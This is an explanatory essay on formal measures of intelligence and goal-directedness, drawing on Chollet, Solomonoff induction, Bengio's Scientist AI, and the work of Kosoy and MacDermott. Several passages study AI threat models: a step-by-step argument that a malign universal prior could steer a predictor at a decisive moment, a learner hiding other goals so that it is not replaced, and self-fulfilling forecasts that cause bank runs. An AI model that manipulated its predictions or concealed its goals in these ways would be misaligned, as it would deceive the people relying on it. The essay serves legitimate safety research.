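A learner with a fixed tendency to generate filters that discard spam would do well on the original task and badly on the reversed one. Averaging over both tasks would lower its score, much as a policy that ignores reward earns nothing overall across the paired environments of Legg and Veness. A wide scope thus favours learners that respond to feedback over learners with a built-in bias towards one result, but only if the evaluator values both tasks. An evaluator who wants only clean inboxes would give the reversed task a value of zero, and the bias would not lower the score.

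### Learning ability as a resource

The reversal supports the view that intelligence is an ability that can serve any goal and includes none of its own. Chollet's formalism is consistent with this view. He assumes that the intelligent system's "goal" (his quotation marks) is to generate skilled programs, but he does "not attempt to model why" it should pursue this goal.

Chollet was more explicit in his interview with Carroll, where he called intelligence "pretty much just a conversion ratio" between the information a system has and its ability to operate in new situations. He thinks a dangerous machine would also need the ability to set its own goals, a system of values on which to base them, and the autonomy to perceive and act without people in between. Someone would have to engineer each of these deliberately, and he thinks the combination would start to be dangerous even before anyone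 added intelligence. He granted that intelligence is not quite harmless, since people may use it for bad purposes, and compared it to efficient energy, which people can use for clean power or for a bomb.

Gurevich quotes the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who similarly holds that intelligent machines need a model of the world but not human instincts for survival and procreation. Hawkins writes that we, the designers, "have to go out of our way to design in motivations".

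Drexler reaches much the same position by looking at how engineers build AI. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* describes intelligence as a resource for solving problems, not an entity. Developers can copy a model and run it millions of times, combine it with others, and update it with data from everywhere. Drexler sees this as a pool of resources, with no single being that could have a set of goals.

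His argument relies on learning being separate from doing, as it typically is in AI development, though never in people. Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that this holds even in standard reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts a system according to the rewards that system earns. The algorithm itself performs no actions, and the agent it trains doesn't learn by acting. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds that a frozen model is stable because it performs its tasks without modifying itself.

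Drexler suspects that people expect intelligent systems to have goals because the only high intelligence they know is a product of evolution. Organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every evolved mind has a drive to survive. Developers select models for how well they perform tasks, and the training objective does not include a model's own survival. According to the 2019 report, people do learn human goals, but a system would not acquire life goals simply by learning to perform many limited tasks, even if it learned with curiosity and imagination.

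A system may still need to understand goals. Chollet lists goal-directedness among the kinds of knowledge that ARC assumes, because people can make sense of many puzzles by imagining that an object in the grid is trying to get somewhere. He thinks this knowledge is helpful but perhaps not strictly necessary. Drexler accepts that AI systems can represent goals, reason about them and behave in goal-directed ways. He regards these as capabilities that a system applies to a task, and denies that they amount to a long-term goal that organises the system.

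### Where goals can still enter

The task values in Chollet's formula are goals set by the evaluator. Chollet says they set the subjective frame of reference for the measure. An evaluator interested in human-like intelligence would place a high value on tasks that matter to people and none on tasks irrelevant to human experience. Suppose one learner scores 0.67 on email and 0.40 on chess, and another scores the reverse. If email has a value of 3 and chess a value of 1, the first learner wins by 1.20 to 0.93. If the values are swapped, the second learner wins by the same margin.

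This is a valid objection to any claim that the measure is neutral, as it was for Goertzel's weighting of goals. But the value of a task does not give the learner a goal. That value is not used in the training phase, so the learner receives no information about it and does not have to share it.

Chollet also assumes an aim in the learner itself, which is more awkward for the goal-agnostic view. If an intelligent system is by definition one that tries to generate good programs, then every intelligent system has at least that goal. However, the formula includes only program lengths, probabilities, the evaluator's values and the skill that the programs reach, with no term for trying. A learner that generates good filters because its code happens to work that way gets the same score as one that wants to generate them, just as the coin player who says "one" out of habit wins as much as the player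 who wants money.

For the same reason, a high score is not evidence that a learner has no goals. A learner that wanted something quite different, and generated good filters only because its developers would otherwise replace it, would also get full marks. A high score does rule out goals that interfere with learning the tasks in the test, such as a desire to appear incompetent, but it is compatible with other goals. Chollet's measure is therefore goal-agnostic in the sense that its score does not depend on goals, but the systems it ranks highly may still have them.

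Whether intelligence requires goals also depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Chollet wants his definition to be useful for research and does not present it as the only true one. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and it follows almost immediately that intelligence does not require goals. Soares's claim was about systems that succeed at long and difficult tasks. In Chollet's terms, such success is skill, which belongs to the skill program. Chollet could therefore be right that efficient learners need no goals, and Soares could also be right that programs able to carry out long projects behave as if they had them.

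A skill program can pursue a goal. One of Chollet's example tasks is WarCraft III, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and destroy one another's bases. A program that plays it well has to collect resources, protect its base and change its plans when an opponent interferes. It keeps redirecting its behaviour towards victory, which is roughly what Soares meant by wanting. If the evaluator's scope includes many games like this, a learner must be able to generate such programs to score highly.

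Chollet calls the skill program the "non-intelligent output artifact" of intelligence. This is consistent with his definitions, but an opponent in the game would still face a program that persistently pursues a win. This objection doesn't affect the measure, because the program's goal still comes from the task. If the scoring function were reversed, the same learner would generate a program that loses as reliably as it can, unless training happened to produce a learned optimiser with some other objective. The objection does count against the idea that people can use a goal-agnostic learner without ever dealing with a system that pursues goals.

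It also limits what Drexler can conclude from separating learning from doing. Freezing a program stops it from learning but not from acting. A chess engine that never changes still pursues checkmate in every game. The separation may make a system's behaviour more predictable and give developers time to test it, as Drexler emphasises, but whether the system has a goal depends on what the frozen program does.

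Drexler's claims allow for this. In his 2019 report, he says that developers could combine AI services into a single agent, and that the unintended emergence of problematic agents "must be a real concern". He accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would favour acquiring resources and preserving itself. But he argues that such a goal results from design choices and the structure of tasks, and is not required for high capability. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* adds that powerful agents offer surprisingly little value, because other ways to organise intelligence are equally capable and easier to manage. This is a forecast about engineering and economics, which Chollet's formula neither supports nor undermines.

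The same is true of Chollet's statement that danger would have to be engineered deliberately. His measure allows for a highly intelligent system without goals, but to show that goals appear only when somebody adds them on purpose, he would need evidence about how developers build AI and what their methods produce. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation he co-founded, treats the matter somewhat differently, counting goal-setting as one component of agentic intelligence.

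Chollet suggests that researchers could build intelligent systems by optimising a computable approximation of his formula. Such a search would keep the learners that scored well, regardless of how they worked internally. The formula penalises the use of information but not computation, time, energy or risk, although Chollet mentions that penalties for these could be added. He notes that in living things, some novelty-seeking behaviour speeds up learning but is also more dangerous. A search that rewarded learners only for needing little experience might therefore favour those that take risks to find informative data. This could happen only if learners could influence what they see. Chollet's formalism allows this, because a skill program's responses during training can change the state of the task. A learner that receives a fixed list of labelled emails has no such influence.

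## Intelligence as prediction, and the case for systems without goals

Legg and Hutter score an agent on reward, and Chollet scores a learner on how efficiently it acquires skills. Other measures need neither rewards nor tasks. The system receives a sequence of data and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and its score depends on how these probabilities compare with the symbol that follows.

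The usual penalty is −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the system gave the symbol that came next. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and zero for certainty in the right symbol. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the total penalty is roughly the length of the file that a standard coding technique would produce from the same predictions, so predicting a sequence well amounts to compressing it. One of the paper's examples is a 592-bit sequence, mostly simple runs of numbers. The common compression program gzip fails to shorten it, a language model's predictions compress it to 416 bits, and a program that generates it is 320 bits long.

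### The ideal predictor and its total error

The ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It weights computable hypotheses in the same way as AIXI and predicts with their average, but takes no actions. The probability it gives to a whole sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(h)) h(x),

where h(x) is the probability of x under hypothesis h. Suppose that one of the hypotheses, μ, is the true source of the data. The sum includes a term for μ and has no negative terms, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

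−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 μ(x) + K(μ).

The total penalty is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than that of someone who knew the true source from the start, however long the sequence is. If a 100-bit program generates the data without randomness, Solomonoff induction's total penalty is at most 100 bits. Giving the right symbol a probability below 1/2 adds more than one bit to the penalty, so this happens fewer than 100 times, even in an infinite sequence. If the source produces bits partly by chance, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have an expected sum of at most (ln 2 / 2) K(μ), or about 35 for a 100-bit source.

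The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. It also describes an ideal predictor, since no program can compute M.

### Sequence puzzles and compression tests

José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from 1998, applies the same theory to puzzles like those in IQ tests, in which the test-taker continues a series of letters. The series a, d, g, j continues with m, because each letter comes three places after the one before. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x is harder because it interleaves two patterns, and its next letter is g. The C-test grades a puzzle's difficulty by the complexity of the simplest program that generates the series, which is 9 for the first example and 12 for the second. IQ tests instead grade difficulty by how many people fail the puzzle.

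Since no algorithm computes K, the C-test uses a variant that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A computer can calculate this variant by trying programs in order. The test also leaves out any series that a similarly simple program would continue differently, so each puzzle has one defensible answer. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) later proposed a broader test that an examiner can stop at any time.

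Recent tests measure how well language models compress data by writing programs. Yoran and colleagues gave models sequences from audio, text and DNA and asked for the shortest program that would output each one. An examiner can check each answer by running the program, so sounding plausible is not enough. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from 2024, failed to reproduce the natural sequences 78% of the time, and GPT-4o failed 40% of the time. A much smaller model trained on artificial sequences beat both on that kind of data but struggled with real data.

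*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) asked models for formulas that reproduce short strings of zeros and ones. A formula can earn full credit if it captures a pattern, a tenth if it only lists the positions of the ones, and a hundredth if it prints the string. The score also depends on how far the formula compresses the string. GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model, 0.042 out of 1, by listing positions every time. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got every string wrong and scored zero.

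These scores are weak evidence about general ability. A model that copied out every string would have beaten GPT-5.2, and only the researchers' own method scored perfectly, which it does by design. The scores are also less relevant to the question of goals than Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' remark that a system could excel at their test while completely lacking goal-directed behaviour.

### What raises the score

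Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 80%. A forecaster who says 80% has an expected penalty of 0.72 bits. Saying 50% raises it to 1 bit, and saying 95% raises it to 0.92. The forecaster does best by reporting the true chance and gets no credit for rain itself. A farmer who hopes for rain and a hotel owner who hopes for sun get the same score if they give the same probabilities.

A system that is indifferent to every outcome in the world can have a perfect prediction score, whereas under universal intelligence a policy that ignores reward scores no better than random action. The prediction measure is therefore goal-agnostic, and more clearly so than Chollet's, which requires an evaluator to choose task values. But an agent that scores well on either measure can still have goals, as the farmer does.

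In a 2023 *FAQ*, porby, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that training on such a score does not tend to produce machines with goals. In porby's terms, a system is goal agnostic if nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser. One of porby's examples shows why the second condition is necessary. A machine does nothing when its switch is in one position and pursues the worst possible outcomes when it is in the other. The machine has no unconditional preferences, but flipping the switch blindly could be disastrous.

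porby's main argument imagines a predictor that learns from the games of two players, one of chess and one of antichess, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. If a preference for losing pieces leaks into the predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training weakens the leak. In antichess the same preference improves the predictions, so training keeps it there. The preference becomes conditional on the game. As the training data expands to other games, ordinary writing, computer programs and physical measurements, fewer and fewer preferences could help with all of it.

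A predictor might acquire the goal of predicting well, and distort one prediction to make later ones easier. porby replies that during training this would increase the penalty on the distorted prediction without any benefit to offset it. When a language model learns from existing text, its predictions don't change the words that come later. But a system rewarded for its total number of correct predictions over an episode could benefit from distorting an early prediction, if its early outputs affected what it had to predict later.

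This is a good argument about what training favours, though it doesn't prove what a particular network will learn. It also applies only to the predictor, and a predictor can imitate things that have goals. If someone prompts it to continue a strong player's chess game, it will play to win. porby accepts that a predictor trained only on one person's behaviour would not be goal agnostic, and sees more risk in heavy reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards, because a system could earn those rewards by pursuing many different goals.

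### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building powerful AI around prediction for this reason. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors call their design Scientist AI. One part generates theories of cause and effect and weights them much as Solomonoff induction does. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories. The system keeps no memory between questions.

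By one definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained with the logarithmic penalty therefore has no goal, but it does have a preference if its designers give one class twice the weight of another.

Scientist AI would also differ from a language model in what it predicts. A language model learns to continue human text and may pick up human drives from it. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote X" as an observation and X as one possible explanation of it. It could then predict that a person will lie to keep a job, without itself learning to lie. People could use it to suggest hypotheses or to block another AI's action when the probability of harm is too high.

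A successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires that training never depend on what happens after anyone uses the predictions. It gives a bound on the risk that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The paper groups possible predictors by their training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

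The inequality is simple, but showing that both numbers are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, that few predictors would make them by chance, and that training contains no signal that would help find those few. This is plausible, but they do not measure C or R for a working system, and they list only the requirements that a conversion of ordinary text into suitable data must meet. The bound also measures danger using the ideal Bayesian predictor's probabilities, so getting closer to that ideal gives no protection if the ideal itself is unsafe.

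### Why the universal prior might be malign

Christiano argued in 2016 that the ideal may indeed be unsafe, and Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, expanded the argument. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a suitable setting. People feed a predictor data from a sensor, then ask what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They use the prediction to make an important decision. The argument then runs as follows:

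1. The universal prior gives less weight to long programs but not to slow ones. A program that simulates a whole universe can be short if the universe has simple laws.
2. Some of these universes eventually contain intelligent beings.
3. Some of the beings realise that people elsewhere make decisions with the universal prior, and that their own universe is one of the programs in it. By controlling the part of their universe that the program reads out, they can influence predictions.
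4. They look for places where someone is using the prior for an important decision, and output the data that the sensor there has recorded.
5. Because the output matches the data, their program keeps its weight.
6. At the decisive moment, they output whatever will make the people act as they wish.

An honest program may also have to be long, because it has to specify the laws of the real universe and the location of the sensor within it. The beings can use fewer bits to specify the location, because they already favour places where important decisions occur. Nobody knows the real lengths of the programs, but if the honest one took 900 bits and the malign one 850, the malign one would start with 2^50 (about a million billion) times the weight. If the lengths were reversed, the honest program would have the same advantage.

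The error bound helps little here because it allows hundreds of errors for a 900-bit source, and a single error about the sealed room might be enough. This could happen even though Solomonoff induction has no goal of its own. It only averages the predictions of its hypotheses, but that average could serve the goals of agents that those hypotheses describe.

Bengio and colleagues doubt that such hypotheses would receive much weight. Adding ten bits of instructions for an agent to a theory divides its prior weight by 1,024, and any change that makes its predictions worse lowers the weight further. This is a good reply to the worry that an otherwise sound theory might contain a hidden agent. It is less effective against Christiano's scenario, in which nobody writes the agents into the program because they evolve from simple laws. But Bengio and colleagues add that a real network has limited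 computing power, so planning a takeover would leave less of it for accurate prediction.

In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist raises a different doubt. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe can't run it or simulate anyone who does. This means they couldn't work out how to use their influence over it. They can simulate people using a practical substitute, but they would have little influence over that, because it would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is very slow.

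A commenter replied that manipulating a process does not require running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of trustworthiness the government will look for without creating a copy of it. nostalgebraist answered that a small difference between an ideal and its approximation sometimes changes the result completely, and gave the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing as an example.

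Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on AIXI with other utility functions, used to reject Christiano's malign prior argument for another reason. He held that if sound reasoning assigns a high probability to being in a simulation whose controllers will interfere, then predicting the interference is correct, and nobody has attacked the predictor. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says he has partly changed his mind.

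One could also limit the programs' running time. A reader commenting on Wyeth's post points out that a predictor restricted in this way still has an error bound relative to every program within the limit. A strict limit would exclude simulated universes, though it might exclude the best benign theories too. Trained networks have far less computing power than Solomonoff induction, so the malign prior is a much more speculative danger for them.

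### Forecasts that make themselves true

A simpler objection is that people act on predictions, and their actions can change what happens. Suppose that depositors trust a predictor's published forecast about their bank. If it gives a 5% chance of failure, they leave their money in, and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it gives 99%, they rush to withdraw, and the chance of failure is 99%. Both forecasts are exactly right, but the expected penalty is 0.29 bits for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the predictor scores better with the forecast that causes the bank run. The score still depends only on accuracy, but a predictor can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict.

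Whether a trained predictor would favour the second forecast depends on how its developers train and select it. If they use only past records, its outputs can't change the answers, so training does not favour forecasting the collapse. If they publish forecasts from several models and keep whichever are most accurate, they will tend to keep models that forecast panics, even if no model was trying to cause one. Training on a fixed record therefore supports the claim that a predictor will have no goals in the world, but selecting models by how accurate their published forecasts are undermines it.

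A fixed record still doesn't determine which of two self-fulfilling forecasts the predictor will give. porby thinks the prompt will usually contain enough information to narrow the choice, but in the bank's case both forecasts would fit everything the predictor knew. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, which has a single answer, perhaps 5%. In a more nervous town the answer might be 30%, and publishing that figure could start a run that makes it wrong.

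The 2026 version of Scientist AI instead has the predictor estimate what would follow from each possible announcement. Separate software then chooses among the forecasts that would turn out to be accurate, using explicit criteria that people can inspect. In the bank example, accuracy alone would favour announcing the collapse, so the criteria would have to include a preference for keeping the bank open.

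## Goal-directedness measured by comparing description lengths

Some researchers have tried to measure directly whether a system has a goal of its own, which high scores for universal intelligence, learning efficiency or prediction leave open. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but for most behaviour, a description of that function is about as long as a list of the behaviour. These researchers hold that a system has a goal to the extent that "it pursues U", where U is a utility function, is a shorter description of what it does than a list of its responses.

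The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than a desire to reach the ground, which would not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their example of a game-playing computer is the network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short. The network plays well even without searching ahead, so a system can have a goal in this sense without planning.

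### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky measured a system's optimization power by how few possible outcomes are at least as good, by the system's preferences, as the one it achieved. If q is the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, the optimization power is −log2 q bits, so reaching the best millionth takes about 20 bits. This measure depends on how likely each outcome would be without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents those likelihoods with a default distribution, which may describe what happens if nobody acts.

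The calculation also requires knowing the preferences. If 30 coin tosses give a random-looking string, anyone can claim that a mind wanted exactly that string and therefore exerted 30 bits of power. Yudkowsky's test is whether stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what happens. Here it doesn't, because stating the preference takes as many bits as stating the string. There must also be no better description without a goal. We don't need to attribute a desire to a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts the tosses just as well.

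A reader pointed out that counting outcomes "at least as good" can mislead. Suppose any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence that there is no optimiser, even though chance produces outcomes that good only once in 1,024 tries.

Optimization power depends only on the outcome, so a system that needed a million attempts scores the same as one that reached the same outcome in ten. Yudkowsky defined intelligence differently, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, which would favour fast learners if experience counts as a resource.

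### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, built a measure that applies to whole policies. She first considered calling a policy goal-directed if it is optimal for some utility function and some prior, meaning a set of expectations about the environment. Every policy passes this test, because the utility function can restate the policy, or the prior can be dogmatic in Leike and Hutter's sense. To exclude these cases, one could require the policy to be much more complex than the utility function and prior combined.

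Plain program length seemed to make this comparison impossible. A policy can be described as "the best policy for this prior and this utility function", which is longer than the prior and utility function only by the fixed length of a planning program. For example, a short program containing the rules of chess, the aim of checkmate and an exhaustive search would play perfectly, even though perfect play looks immensely complicated. The program would take far too long to run.

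Kosoy therefore put a price on computation. Her cost C combines a program's length with the time and memory needed to prepare it and to run it, which correspond roughly to training a system and using it. Time enters as a logarithm, so that a brute-force search through 2^n possibilities costs about as much as writing n bits into the program. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

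C(π′) ≥ D(ζ) + C(U) + g.

"As well" refers to expected utility under the prior ζ. D(ζ) measures how far ζ departs from a standard prior that favours simple environments.

In an invented example, the utility function has a description length of 50 units, the prior 30, and the shortest policy that does as well 140, so g = 140 − 50 − 30 = 60. An arbitrary table of responses could also have a description length of 140. A utility function that only this table satisfies has to contain the table, so its length is also about 140, and g is about 0 even if the prior has length 0. Writing the table into the prior instead would add about the same length.

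A policy's score for a goal can't exceed the description length of the simplest policy that does as well, which may be far shorter than the policy's own description. For example, a control system might take 5,000 units to describe and do nothing except keep a room at 20 degrees. If a thermostat that takes 15 units to describe does this equally well, the control system can't score more than 15 for that goal.

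Brute-force search also limits the score. A program could contain the utility function and the prior, which take up 80 units, and try out possible plans. If trying 2^25 plans were enough to match the original policy, the program would come to about 105 units in total, and g could be at most about 25. An agent with an easy goal therefore scores low, however consistently it pursues it. For example, a robot that always takes the shortest route to its charger behaves as if reaching it were its goal, but it scores low because short, fast programs can find shortest routes.

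Kosoy later found that an unbounded version, with no price on computation, also works. No program can compute the universal prior, so "the best policy for the universal prior" describes a policy without supplying a program that carries it out, and the objection about chess no longer applies. AIXI's score is infinite, because no computable policy earns as much expected utility. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, gives this version as

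g(π) = sup [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

The minimum is over policies π′ that do at least as well as π. The supremum (least upper bound) is over computable utility functions U and universal machines M. The choice of M determines the prior.

A commenter objected that some very goal-directed programs would still score low. A planner that approximates AIXI gets better the longer it runs, and a few bits can specify an extremely long running time. Such a planner could pursue its goal almost perfectly even though its program is only slightly longer than its utility function. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said she expects the unbounded version to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to take computation into account.

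The measure is less sensitive to the reference machine than universal intelligence is. Changing the machine shifts g by at most a constant but can reverse a ranking by Υ. A constant of a few thousand bits would still be far larger than a score of 60, so only large scores are informative. Kosoy accepts that there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock.

### Whether a high score determines the goal

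A high g implies by definition that some fairly simple goal accounts for the behaviour, but several different goals might do so. Kosoy conjectured that highly intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions, meaning that if two pairs of prior and utility function both give a policy a very high score, a policy that is optimal for one pair is almost optimal for the other. If the conjecture is true, an assistant could watch a highly intelligent agent and serve its goals well, despite the argument that simplicity cannot be used to separate what people want from how well they plan.

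Kosoy later said she thinks her formal statement of the conjecture is false, though another version might work. A reader objected that even a true version would not identify the utility function, because two different functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the aim is to find behaviour that serves the unknown function, which does not require identifying it.

In 2023 Kosoy proposed a narrower conjecture: if a policy is exactly AIXI for two computable utility functions, then around any given history, one function is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A discussion with another reader showed that this fails too. If an agent never presses a certain button, changing the utility of everything after a press to zero, the lowest possible value, gives it no reason to start pressing. Its policy is therefore optimal for both the original and the changed function. Kosoy called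 the conjecture as stated "obviously false" and suggested ways to repair it. So even perfect behaviour can fail to determine what an agent wants in situations that it always avoids.

Random bits easily produce complex policies, but she expects most of these not to be goal-directed. She also conjectures that if a program turns random bits into policies, their average goal-directedness score is at most about the program's own complexity. If this is true, then in the unbounded version a short program would be very unlikely to produce a highly goal-directed policy by chance.

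### Agents and devices

Legg, who had earlier devised universal intelligence with Hutter, worked with Orseau and McGill on a related comparison that gives a probability instead of a score. A device, in their terms, maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent chooses actions that are best for some utility function, apart from occasional errors. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

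P(agent) = A / (A + B).

A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over possible agents, and B is the same average over possible devices. If both are converted to description lengths, the odds in favour of the agent hypothesis double for each bit by which its description is shorter than the device hypothesis's.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices choose each move based on the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it. The possible agents each try to reach one of the balloons. The table shows their results, converted to bits.

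| Behaviour of the triangle | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a slow route | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Changes from one balloon to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device (92%) |

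The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was hard enough to reach that the goal still explained the path better than a device description did. For the triangle that changed balloons, Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals. Without switching, the agent description took 133 bits, which was longer than the device description.

The results depend on which goals the observer considers. The observer's four goals did not include running in circles or avoiding walls, so it was more likely to classify systems that did these things as devices. This is reasonable for a small demonstration, but an observer may also mistake a real system for a device if it leaves out the system's actual goal.

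Allowing all computable devices leads to the difficulty Kosoy met. The universal prior includes an interpreter that turns any agent into a device, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a constant number of extra bits, however long one observes it. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving devices the speed prior, which also penalises running time. But agent descriptions still carry no penalty for planning time, so almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose, for instance, counting the length of the utility function twice. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

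### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues U than by guessing at random. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These model policies stand for agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence. The score uses whichever model policy q predicts the real policy π best:

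MEG(π, U) = max E [ Σ ( ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ].

The sum is over decisions. For each decision, d is the option that π chooses, s is the information available to π, and n is the number of options. The expectation E is an average over what happens when the system follows π.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes one way or the other. Random guessing gives each move a probability of 1/2, so its log score is −0.69. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese predicts every move with certainty, and the goal-directedness is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or one bit. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy does too, with an average log score of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, though they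 note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If the utility function is unknown, the evaluator can search for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. If the set of candidate functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so the evaluator has to specify which variables the goal can be about. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Kosoy allows utility functions over actions but penalizes their complexity.

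The researchers ran two experiments in a grid world with a cliff, a goal square, and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. In one, they lengthened the goal region. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. When many policies can succeed, success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at the goal. But the best-fitting utility function, which they searched for with a small neural network, still scored between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained it well.

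In the other experiment, the policies made random errors. At an error rate of 10%, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, while the fitted utility function scored 26.1. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The true reward may have scored low because the model assumes that agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies erred as often beside the cliff as away from it. A system can therefore appear to have little of the goal its designers gave it because its errors don't fit the measure's assumptions.

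The measure cannot reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. They compare a goal only with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with the best mechanical description. The score also depends on the situations the policy usually encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal.

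### The reward-sampling ratio

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One draws a reward function at random and takes a policy that is optimal for it. The other picks any policy, all with equal probability. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

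With ten states and four actions, there are 4^10 policies, or about a million. If a policy is the only optimal one for one in 100,000 random reward functions, its ratio is about 10, and specifying it through a reward function saves log2 10, or about 3.3 bits. Another version draws sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few places, as a substitute for simple goals.

Nobody can check every reward function, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives the reward method a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. In small artificial environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever. Policies that kept moving and passed through states with many exits got higher ratios. But in environments with random connections, almost every policy was optimal about equally often, so the classifier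 had little to detect.

The evidence from larger systems is weaker. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A good measure should have rated the altered policies lower, but the classifier rated them about the same. Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with feedback either on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on only one. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish the two versions, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the training method affects a model's internal activity, but a model that gets sparse feedback need not have a goal.

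### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes subtracting the complexity of a utility function from the complexity of an agent's behaviour. The function is the simplest one for which the behaviour would be optimal if the environment were predicted by Solomonoff induction. It also proposes subtracting the number of bits needed to single out the behaviour from all others that are optimal for the same function. Without this second term, a function that always returns 0 would explain any behaviour, since every behaviour is optimal for it.

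A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because the goal "give the right answer" is as complex to describe as the behaviour of giving it. The post puts humans somewhere in the middle and a paperclip-maximising AI at the top, because the AI's behaviour is very complex and its goal is little longer than a test for paperclips. But if the AI consists of a general planning program and that test, its behaviour also has a short description, which is longer than the goal's by at most about the length of the planner. The measure also requires behaviour to be optimal. A real AI makes mistakes, so the utility function would have to include each kind of mistake to make its behaviour count as optimal. Kosoy's measure avoids this problem because it is based on how hard it is to do as well as the agent, which need not be optimal.

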